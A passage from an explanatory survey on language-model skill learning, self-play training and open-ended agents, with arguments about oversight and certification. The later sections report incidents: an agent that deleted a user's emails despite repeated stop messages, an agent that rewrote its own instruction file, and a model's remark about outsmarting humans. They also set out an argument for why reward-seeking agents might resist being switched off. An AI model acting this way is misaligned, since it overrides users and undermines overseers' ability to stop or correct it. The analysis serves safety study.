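A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It samples each token from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question in several ways. This is useful when a program can check the answers, because one correct attempt is enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

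pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer is 75% with two attempts and 97% with five. But attempts by the same model are often alike, and training it to answer correctly can make them even more alike. For example, a model that assigns a 70% probability to "yes" being right earns the most reward by always answering "yes", so a second attempt doesn't raise the chance of a correct answer.

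Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, apply mutual-information skill learning to this problem. Their method puts a short prefix before the question, such as the word "Strategy" and a number from 1 to 5. The number is the skill code z. For a question x and an answer τ, the objective is

I(τ; z | x) = E[ln p(τ | x, z) − ln p(τ | x)].

This is the mutual information that DIAYN uses, with answers in place of states. The method needs no discriminator, because a language model already computes the probability of every token and the program can simply compare these probabilities under all the codes. The reward for an answer is

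r = Σₜ ln [p(yₜ | z) / ((1/N) Σ p(yₜ | z′))],

where yₜ is token t and N is the number of codes. Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the code in use and 0.1 under each of the other four, the average is 0.2 and the token adds ln 3, or 1.10.

Shah and colleagues treat the average of this reward as an estimate of the mutual information, but the average can be much larger than the mutual information. With five codes, the mutual information cannot exceed ln 5, about 1.61. The formula gives all five codes equal weight at every token, even after earlier tokens have revealed the code, so each token can contribute as much as 1.61. A long answer in a distinctive style can therefore receive far more reward than a short one that is just as easy to recognise.

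The case for the method rests on a link between mutual information and pass@k. Suppose the original model solves a problem half the time. After training, it succeeds 90% of the time under one code and 10% under another. The average is still 50%, but one attempt under each code now succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%, instead of 75%. Shah and colleagues prove that

1 − exp(−C₁η²I²) ≤ G ≤ 1 − exp(−C₂I),

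where I is the mutual information and G is the share of the original model's failures that the codes remove, which is 64% in this example. C₁ and C₂ depend on the number of attempts, and C₂ also depends on the success rate of the best code.

The upper bound means that a large gain requires a lot of mutual information. The lower bound guarantees a gain only under two assumptions. The codes must average out to the original model, and a code that changes the answers must also change the chance of success, by at least η times as much. Five codes that gave the same solution in five languages would have high mutual information but no effect on pass@k. The second assumption simply excludes such cases, which raise the same problem as the adjacent floor tiles.

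In a small test, a model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. When Shah and colleagues trained it only for correctness, it succeeded 79.3% of the time, whether it had one attempt or five. With the mutual-information reward, it succeeded 89.7% of the time with five attempts but only 39.0% with one. The codes had specialised in different arithmetic operations, some of which rarely worked.

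The researchers also trained larger models on 2,000 school word problems and tested them on 500 others. Qwen 2.5-7B's pass@k rose by 3.8 points with a reward for correctness alone and by 7.0 with both rewards, with no loss of accuracy on single attempts. For Llama 3.1-8B, the gains were 2.8 and 3.6 points. A smaller model already trained heavily in reasoning gained 5.2 points with the correctness reward but lost 9.8 with both. Qwen's additional gain from using both rewards amounts to 16 of the 500 problems, and the main results exclude runs in which training failed, so the method may be less reliable than these figures suggest.

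Qwen also improved by 5.2 points with the mutual-information reward alone, although nobody had marked any answers as right or wrong. But on a programming test, models trained with the extra reward generally did no better than those without it. The user still chooses the question, and the code selects an approach. The code's meaning is as arbitrary as that of a DIAYN code, although anyone can read the resulting answers.

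### Writing problems and solving them

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, leave the choice of question to the model as well. One language model both proposes programming problems and solves them, in a repeating loop:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, usually a short Python program with an input.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain sensitive packages or give different outputs in two runs. For the rest, it records the output.
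3. The model tries to solve the problem with one part missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the solution, and the model trains on its performance in both roles.

A correct solution earns 1. If the model solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

r = 1 − s,

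or zero if s is 0 or 1. A problem that the model solves half the time earns 0.5, and one it solves once in ten attempts earns 0.9. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the most reward to the hardest problems the model can solve at all.

The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on standard mathematics and programming tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Larger models gained more.

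Learning which problems to propose contributed little to the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained a related model only to solve problems, and prompted it to propose them, its score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that simulated bodies benefited even from practice tasks that came from a random discriminator. In both cases, much of the benefit seems to come from practice with reliable feedback, so a good score is weak evidence that the model chose its tasks well.

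Other researchers have adapted the loop to new kinds of problem. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model writes simpler versions of mathematical problems it has failed to solve, and the proof checker Lean tests its attempts. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) generates practice problems for a single target problem. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, which writes code to draw the pictures for visual questions. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information.

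### Who marks the answers

Python can mark a program, but many questions have no such checker. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replace it with a vote. They make two copies of a language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the Challenger earns

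r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn the maximum of 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn nothing. The Solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven answers agreed.

Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics tests over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models began to decline sooner. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge how often the Solver's majority answer was right. That share fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as the questions became harder. The reward contributes to this decline because it directs the Challenger towards questions the Solver answers inconsistently, where the majority answer is least reliable.

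The lack of a checker did not hurt R-Zero's results at first. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it scored higher than Absolute Zero on mathematics with all four models tested, although R-Zero trains on mathematics and Absolute Zero trains on programming.

A model's confidence can serve as a reward too, usually on questions that people have already collected. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that votes and confidence share a limit, because both make the model surer of what it already tends to answer. For votes, they show that if the model gives the majority answer with probability p, the best policy under that reward gives it with probability

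p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets the penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, a majority answer with a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% if training reaches this optimum each time. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

He and colleagues tested five such rewards on a small Qwen model. All of them improved its results at first and later made them worse. One reward for confidence led to very short answers, and two others led to repetitive ones. Even with the most stable settings, training by votes collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When the researchers trained the model on 25 separate problems using its confidence as the reward, its usual answer switched between right and wrong on only three. Training on very small sets of problems avoided the collapse, and making the model more confident in wrong answers to some problems could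 even help it solve others.

He and colleagues mention DIAYN as related to the confidence rewards, since its reward also rises when a model is confident. But DIAYN's discriminator has a true code to match, whereas R-Zero's loop has no access to the true answer.

Some later systems bring back outside material. According to the summary in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Few uses labeled examples, and SPICE takes its questions and reference answers from documents. Agent0 lets the model use tools but still relies on a vote.

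| System | What decides whether an answer is right | Is there supervision from outside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A Python interpreter | Yes |
| *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* | The proof checker Lean | Yes |
| SPICE | Reference answers drawn from documents | Partly, because the model writes the answers |
| R-Zero and Agent0 | A vote among the model's own answers | No |
| Confidence rewards | The probabilities the model gives its own words | No |

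A code checker still provides outside supervision, even if no person looks at the individual problems, because people built Python, chose the forms a problem could take and listed the forbidden packages. But this supervision is narrow. Running a program can show that it returns 12, but not whether it was worth writing or what else someone might do with it. All these systems also start from models trained on human text, so "zero data" means only that nobody supplied the practice problems.

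The reward does not ensure that the problems are varied either. R-Zero's penalty compares wording within one batch, so the Challenger could repeat the same calculation in different words. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes much of the collapse in self-play to what it calls "Diversity Illusion". Its remedy keeps a memory of earlier questions and compares questions by the skills they require.

### Agents left without a task

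*Is this machine playing?* looks at what a trained model does when nobody gives it a task. The researchers connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a text description of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Thirteen agents each ran for 30 hours. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its conversation history, but the agent kept a folder of its notes and programs.

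There was no reward, and the model's weights did not change. The first message was "Begin", and a program asked the agent to continue whenever it stopped. The instructions mentioned no activity, but they described the agent as curious and easily bored, and told it to carry on with whatever it wanted to do. To see how much this description mattered, the researchers ran five more agents with much shorter instructions that left it out. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

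The agents built towers, climbed, tested the physics of the island and invented sports such as bowling with the rock. One spelled its name in cubes. Another drew a new figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, including a butterfly and a sailboat. A third claimed a record of 50 juggling catches, but withdrew it after checking its data and finding that the cubes had hardly left its hands.

Agents with other models did much less. Only one of the five agents that used GPT-5.5 recorded building a tower, and none of the five that used Kimi K2.6 recorded drawing a pattern. The island was the same, so the activities depended heavily on the model or the software around it. The ideas for bowling and sailboats presumably came from human text, much as a robot's body can shape the skills it learns.

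The researchers then tested whether the 30 hours had been useful. They gave the experienced agents and 13 new agents with empty notes an hour for each of four tasks.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
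| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but the two worst towers | Similar scores |

Because only the notes differed, the researchers could edit them to find out what caused the improvement. One agent had written that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six, and its other scores stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted this claim.

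The experienced agents had clearly learned something, but the comparison does not show that they learned it because they chose their own activities. Agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned tasks might have learned as much or more. While exploring freely, six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in the middle of a jump, which the island's designers had not known.

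In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent that has to state a task before it acts. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and gave it a folder in which it could list, read and write files and run code. If the user supplied no task, they instructed the agent to propose one. The agent then tried to solve the task and could save notes for the next run.

When left to choose its own tasks, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to recognise square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in the text such models are trained on. The agent solved them well, but often proposed a task again because it had not recorded finishing it. It explored its folder only when the instructions encouraged it to, and then often read the same files repeatedly.

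The two studies differ in their models, worlds and instructions, so comparing them cannot show whether asking for a task makes an agent less inventive. Nachkov and colleagues describe only what they observed and did not test whether the self-chosen tasks helped the agent later.

### What a written goal tells an overseer

A person who reads "build a heart out of cubes" knows roughly what to expect and can object before the agent moves anything. A program can search thousands of such sentences for tasks that involve deleting files. By contrast, a person can't tell what code 17 does until somebody has run it, and its effect may change with the starting point, as it did with METRA's codes. A sentence can also describe a goal in situations that nobody has tested. For example, one agent on the island planned to hop round a circle of cubes without touching the ground, and a person would recognise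 a failure wherever the circle was.

Goals stated in words are also easier to correct. When a user asked Nachkov and colleagues' agent for more novel tasks, it changed its next task to match. But it did not save the request, so the effect soon disappeared. An overseer would have to check that the agent had saved a correction in its lasting notes.

A skill code has one advantage over a sentence, which is that a person can change the code and measure the effect. A sentence has a clear meaning, but its influence on the behaviour is uncertain.

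A written task may not reveal what the training rewarded. R-Zero's Challenger writes ordinary mathematics questions, and a reader would probably conclude that it was trained to teach mathematics. A person has to read the reward formula to learn that the Challenger's reward depends on whether about half of the Solver's answers agree, which an ambiguous question can bring about just as a difficult one can.

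An agent's description of its goal may also be accurate but leave out what could go wrong. One agent on the island announced that it would experiment with throwing the ring, then threw it too hard and lost it in the sea until the next reset.

An agent's account of its reasons can be wrong too. One agent marked its claim that jumping was useless for climbing as "verified", though other agents routinely climbed by jumping. Another said the ring flew far because of its aerodynamic shape, but the island's physics did not include aerodynamics. The researchers say they did not identify the internal mechanisms behind the agents' behaviour, so a stated wish to build a heart is evidence about those mechanisms but does not establish what they are.

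Alarming statements from a model are just as hard to interpret. While Zhao and colleagues were training a Llama model, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The reward depended on the response's format and on what happened when Python ran the code, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged the sentence. The model may have had a tendency to pursue such an aim, or it may have imitated a style of writing from its original training. Zhao and colleagues take the episode as a sign that systems like theirs still need oversight.

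The researchers edited techniques and beliefs in the island agents' notes, and the same method could test whether a written goal affects what an agent does. Someone could replace "heart" with "star" in an agent's plan, restart the agent from the same position and see which shape it builds. If it still built a heart, the written plan was not guiding it. If it built a star, the plan did have an effect, but the test would not show why the agent had originally chosen a heart.

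## Arguments about prediction and oversight

An agent's test results may stop applying if it keeps acquiring skills or goals after the test, so people need some way to notice when this happens and step in.

### Why one safety test may not be enough

*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can certify an open-ended system once and for all. It takes its definition of open-ended from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). An observer watches the system produce a series of *artifacts*, such as behaviours, programs or discoveries, and learns to predict later ones. The system is open-ended if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that an observer who stops learning at any time will always find some later artifacts harder to predict. Learnability means that an observer who watches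 for longer predicts better.

Safety then depends on when someone assesses it. Sheth and colleagues define the risk of a future artifact A, as estimated at time t, as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

where h(A) is the harm it does and M_t is the observer's predictive model at that time. The risk is acceptable if it is no greater than a threshold ε. A certificate fails if one future artifact has R_t ≤ ε but a later one has R_t > ε.

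Suppose the owner of a household robot will tolerate expected damage of up to €5 a month. After some tests, the owner expects €2 of damage in the next month, when the robot can only push cups, and €20 in the sixth month, when it may have learned to open cupboards. The tests justify using the robot for the next month, but not indefinitely.

Both estimates in the formula use what the observer knows at time t, so it covers only risks that the observer can already foresee. It misses the worse case of an artifact that looks safe at time t but later turns out to be dangerous. Novelty also doesn't imply harm, since a system that wrote increasingly strange poems would be just as hard to predict. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that novelty and learnability alone do not settle whether a system is aligned with human values. Their argument is therefore a good reason to repeat safety tests, but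 it does not show that later behaviour will be worse.

### How much a fixed objective helps

Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning. A fixed reward gives an observer some basis for predicting what a trained agent will do, because the agent is more likely to do things that earn a high reward. They write that open-ended systems lack "such a stabilizing objective".

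Under the definition Hughes and colleagues use, a system can be open-ended even if its objective never changes. They count AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as open-ended. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players but that those players could learn from. Its objective throughout was to win.

Agents that learn skills with a discriminator have a fixed objective too. DIAYN always maximises the same combination of recognisable skills and random actions, and only the reward changes as the discriminator learns. An overseer who knows this can predict that the skills will become easier to tell apart. With 50 codes, the mutual information can't exceed ln 50, so the agent has little reason to keep changing once every skill is recognisable. It is open-ended for a while at most, like AdA, an agent described by Hughes and colleagues that trained on a space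 of 25 billion possible tasks and whose novelty began to level off after about a month.

But an overseer needs to predict the agent's behaviour, and knowing the objective mostly helps predict its score. The theorems showed that countless sets of skills reach the same maximum score. If training continues, the reward for the same act can also change from one week to the next.

Stopping the training helps more, because an overseer can then test each code of an unchanging policy, but this still takes many tests. If a code runs ten times without an accident, its true accident rate could be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 accident-free runs per code, or about 15,000 runs for 50 codes. At ten seconds each, those runs take about 42 hours and cover only one starting position, which can matter a lot, as it did for METRA's codes.

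If the agent keeps learning, testing has to continue too. Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation and suggest "complexity budgets", which limit how much successive artifacts can change. For example, an agent that adds codes during training could add five and then wait for someone to test them.

### What the reported incidents show

Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used, but they cite several incidents as early signs of the problem. Most involve OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf.

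The best-documented incident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue explains in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that she had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing without her permission. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the agent's working record to fit the model's limits, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting emails in bulk and continued after Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it there. Goldman reports that it deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

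The agent was working on a task that Yue had assigned. It did more than make the suggestions she had asked for, but nothing indicates that it had set itself a new goal. Someone suggested that standing instructions to be proactive might have caused the problem. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find. The incident does show that weeks of good results in a small test may not carry over to a larger setting, a problem that also affects agents with fixed tasks.

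Sheth and colleagues describe another incident that comes closer to self-direction. An OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a file that shapes its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. Such edits are technically easy. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that an agent can rewrite these files, which the software then feeds back to the model. Sheth and colleagues rely on a single post from a company called CrewClaw, and they don't say what the owner had asked the agent to do. The incident is evidence that an agent can alter its own instructions, but not that it did so for a goal it had chosen.

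They also mention changes in behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month. Willison reproduces a page on which Moltbook invites owners to send an agent by telling it to read and follow a file of instructions. Agents that joined this way were therefore assigned to take part, though they may have chosen what to post. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) notes continuing debate about how many of the participants are really agents, so people may have caused some of the changes.

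*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) provides stronger evidence for repeated testing. It reports that personal agents became more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in outside material after learning from their users' feedback, though those agents had not set their own goals either.

### The skill code as a means of control

The skill code lets a person choose among an agent's behaviours, and mutual information measures how much that choice affects what the discriminator observes. With 50 equally likely codes and a discriminator that always identifies the right one, the mutual information is 3.91 nats.

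The person may care about something else, though. Suppose 40 of the codes make a robot fall over in 40 recognisable ways, while the other ten keep it upright. For someone who cares only whether the robot stays up, the code carries

−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.50 nats,

about an eighth as much.

Someone also has to run the policy with each code and label the resulting behaviour. This is manageable for 50 codes, but if the codes are continuous, a person can only try some of them and hope that the ones in between produce similar behaviour. The labels apply to one trained policy, and a new training run may give every code a different meaning. A person can't select a behaviour that the agent never learned. None of the skills the ant learned in the DIAYN experiments made it walk in a straight line, so someone who wanted that would have had to train the ant further or steer it by switching between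 codes.

One practical advantage of a short list of codes is that an operator can restrict it. If tests show that 12 of 50 codes are acceptable, the software can reject the other 38. Screening every sentence that someone might give a language model is much harder. The operator would still have to test switches between the approved codes, as with the boxing humanoid.

A skill code can't replace an off switch, because the agent may not have learned any skill that amounts to stopping. Yue's messages also show that it is dangerous to rely on a control that works only if the agent responds to it.

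### Creativity against control

People build open-ended systems partly to get results they could not have specified, which makes it hard to rule out bad results in advance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this a tension between creativity and control. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

- The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes to get, including safety.
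- The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm rewards.
- The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents tend to pursue.

DIAYN rewards skills for being recognisable, so the agent may learn to fall over even if the experimenter hopes for a useful set of skills. In an ordinary task, the designer tries to write the ideal objective into the reward, but in open-ended search the designer can only guess which incentives will eventually lead to something good.

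Ecoffet and colleagues use the example of evolution, which favours survival and reproduction, yet people have desires of their own and use birth control. They regard much of this difference as fortunate because it lets people pursue justice, creativity and other things besides reproduction. Open-ended search might likewise produce agents that move beyond a crude incentive. But such agents might also move beyond a good incentive, so this possibility offers an overseer little reassurance.

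Biology gives mixed evidence about how well people can steer such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused severe ecological damage and did not solve the problem they were meant to solve. A likely reason is that the breeders could inspect every generation and choose which foxes would reproduce, while nobody could remove the toads once they were released. If so, being able to intervene along the way matters more for control than predicting the final result.

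Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mainly propose experiments. In one, researchers would copy a system partway through a run, continue the copies with different random seeds, and measure how far they diverge. DIAYN provides limited related evidence. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the seed had little visible effect on the kinds of skills their agents learned, though they used simple simulations and a fixed set of codes. In another proposed experiment, an agent would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

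Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI has to be open-ended. By definition, such a system would perform a wide range of tasks better than any human can, so it would have to find solutions that nobody knows. They think a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough, because discovery involves testing ideas and building on the results. They also acknowledge the danger, describing open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and saying that nobody yet knows how to direct one effectively while keeping it open-ended.

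They also point out that a system is no longer learnable, and so no longer open-ended for human observers, if people can't understand what it produces. This gives developers a reason to keep people informed, but people may understand a system's behavior too late to prevent harm. For example, an overseer might work out why a robot climbed a bookcase only after it has done so.

Even if Hughes and colleagues are right, superhuman AI may not need to choose its own goals. AlphaGo discovered new strategies for an objective that people had set, and a person could similarly assign a scientific problem and leave only the method to the system. The distinction between choosing goals and choosing methods becomes less useful when the assignment is very broad, such as to learn as much as possible, because the system then has to decide what to work on.

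Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. They give examples but no proof. Hussonnois and colleagues' preference experiment suggests that control can require little sacrifice when people already know which dangers to mark.

### Empowerment and power-seeking

Ecoffet and colleagues cite a standard thought experiment in AI safety, in which a superintelligent system that makes paperclips takes over the planet's resources to make more of them. Power is useful to the system only as a means to its objective. Rewarding an agent for control over its environment might seem even more dangerous, because control is then the objective itself.

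The worry is strongest for agents that maximise potential empowerment, the influence they could have. Suppose a robot in a locked room can bring about four distinguishable outcomes, and a key would raise this to 40. Taking the key increases its empowerment from ln 4 (1.39 nats) to ln 40 (3.69 nats). If someone switches the robot off, its actions no longer have any effect, so its empowerment falls to zero. An agent that seeks states with high empowerment therefore has a direct reason to take the key and avoid being switched off.

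Skill learning instead rewards the robot for behaving distinguishably under different codes. With two codes, it can earn the maximum reward of ln 2 by going to opposite corners of the locked room, so getting the key would not increase its reward. It could even allow itself to be switched off under code 1 and stay on under code 2, as long as the discriminator can tell the difference. The argument about empowerment therefore does not directly apply to skill learning.

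Some design choices could bring the problem back, such as the constant −ln p(z) in DIAYN's reward. With 50 codes and a discriminator that gives the right code a probability of 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 3.81 per step. If switching it off ends the episode 100 steps early, it loses 381 in reward. Without the constant, it would lose about 0.105 per step, so ending 100 steps early would increase its total reward by about 10.5. The constant doesn't affect how recognisable a skill is, but it can determine whether the agent gains or loses reward by being switched off. This matters only if the agent experiences such endings during training and can influence them.

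Increasing the number of codes from 50 to 500 raises the maximum reward by 2.30 nats, and an agent that has run out of distinguishable outcomes would need new places or objects to earn the extra reward. METRA's distance-based reward has no such ceiling and favours states that take a long time to reach, which could include states where the agent has acquired more resources. If the discriminator's input includes the positions of people, the agent earns reward for making them move differently under each code.

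The closest experimental evidence is that the simulated hopper, whose episode ended when it fell, mostly learned to stay upright. This fits the calculation about the constant, but it is modest evidence because staying upright is very different from resisting an operator. A trained skill policy also repeats what training reinforced rather than calculating mutual information when it acts, so it might not seek power in a situation that training never included. Researchers could test the worry more directly by giving agents an off switch they can block, then varying the constant, the number of codes and the discriminator's input.

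### Purposes, desires and goals

Limiting an agent's power would not make it useful, and its user would still have to convey what it is for. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for doing this. A *purpose* is what a designer or user wants, such as fruit sorted into different containers. A *desire* is the robot's internal representation of what it should bring about, in a form that applies in many settings. A *goal* is a specific result in one setting, such as apples in the pot and pears on the plate.

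Desires come in two kinds. Designers build in *needs*, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robot learns *missions* from its users. If f matches each point m of a mission to a point of the user's purpose, the mission takes over the user's utility:

u_mission(m) = u_purpose(f(m)).

The hard part is getting f right, which Baldassarre and colleagues call the purpose–desire alignment problem. If f is correct, the user and the robot will count the same states of the world as successes, even though they perceive them through different senses. The equation describes this result but not how to achieve it.

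They suggest three ways to give a robot a purpose. A designer can build the purpose in, but only if it is known in advance. The robot can infer it from examples, but a few baskets of apples might mean "collect apples" or "collect fruit". Or the user and the robot can share a language, although they may understand the same words differently. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' system had this problem when users' descriptions were ambiguous.

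Success also depends on how much the user wants. One user may need the robot to achieve the purpose in only one way, while another wants it to master every way so that they can choose later. If ten arrangements of fruit would serve the purpose, and the robot can produce three of them 90% of the time and the rest never, it scores 0.9 by the first standard and 0.27 by the second.

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imagined robot that should visit people during the day. It earns 1 for a daytime visit, but nothing discourages it from also visiting at night. After watching it, the user adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of 1 for recharging at night, so a night with both earns −9. A user might correct a purpose step by step in this way, but may discover an omission only after the robot has acted on it. Adding up rewards is also risky, since eleven rewarded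 acts would outweigh one forbidden visit. The framework therefore allows a strict order as well, in which the robot must satisfy safety desires before any others count.

### Acceptable misalignment

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that developers should stop using maximum alignment as the test of whether an autonomous robot is fit for use. They consider full alignment impossible because people disagree about who should choose a robot's values and which to include, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them with all their exceptions. Even a closely aligned robot might learn something unacceptable. They therefore ask when society can accept the *residual risk*, the potential for harm that remains after safety measures.

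Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions. The risk must be *limited*, which depends on how likely and severe an accident is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks could add up. A frequent fault may be tolerable if it is easy to repair, and a catastrophe may be unacceptable even if it is unlikely. The risk must also be *justified*, so a company can't accept it simply because customers buy the robot, particularly if workers or vulnerable people bear most of the danger. Finally, the judgement must remain *modifiable*. The researchers compare this with playground equipment that once seemed safe but has begun to burn children as summers become hotter.

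This answers the certification argument better than a single test would, because it treats approval as provisional. Van Lier and colleagues propose four stages:

1. Developers make the robot reliable and ensure that its appearance does not mislead people about its abilities.
2. Experts decide where it may work and under what conditions.
3. An organisation such as a museum or hospital introduces it gradually and works out which learned behaviours are acceptable.
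4. Private users receive it, with learning restricted to the range of behaviour approved in the third stage.

Some researchers do not expect anyone to predict exactly what a robot will do. They argue that people live safely with animals because they know roughly what an animal can and can't do. This is convincing for physical limits, since a robot arm bolted to a table can't leave the room, whatever skills it learns. It is less convincing for learned behaviour, because people have long experience with dogs and none with a newly trained policy. A small change to the discriminator's input can also change which skills the agent learns without visibly changing its body.

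The fourth stage depends on keeping the robot's learning within the approved range, but van Lier and colleagues do not explain how to do this. The methods for constrained skill learning are a possible starting point, but they rely on estimates of what is unsafe, which can be wrong. An overseer would also have to decide whether a new skill falls within the approved range. If the robot uses an arbitrary skill code, the overseer would have to run the skill first, preferably in simulation or a closed space.

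Van Lier and colleagues developed their framework for robots and leave its use with language models to future work. The incident with Yue's inbox suggests that some of the framework would apply to language models too. It requires that people can still intervene effectively and shut the system down, and Yue's agent failed that requirement when she could not stop it from her phone. Van Lier and colleagues also do not settle who would oversee the stages or what laws would make developers follow them.
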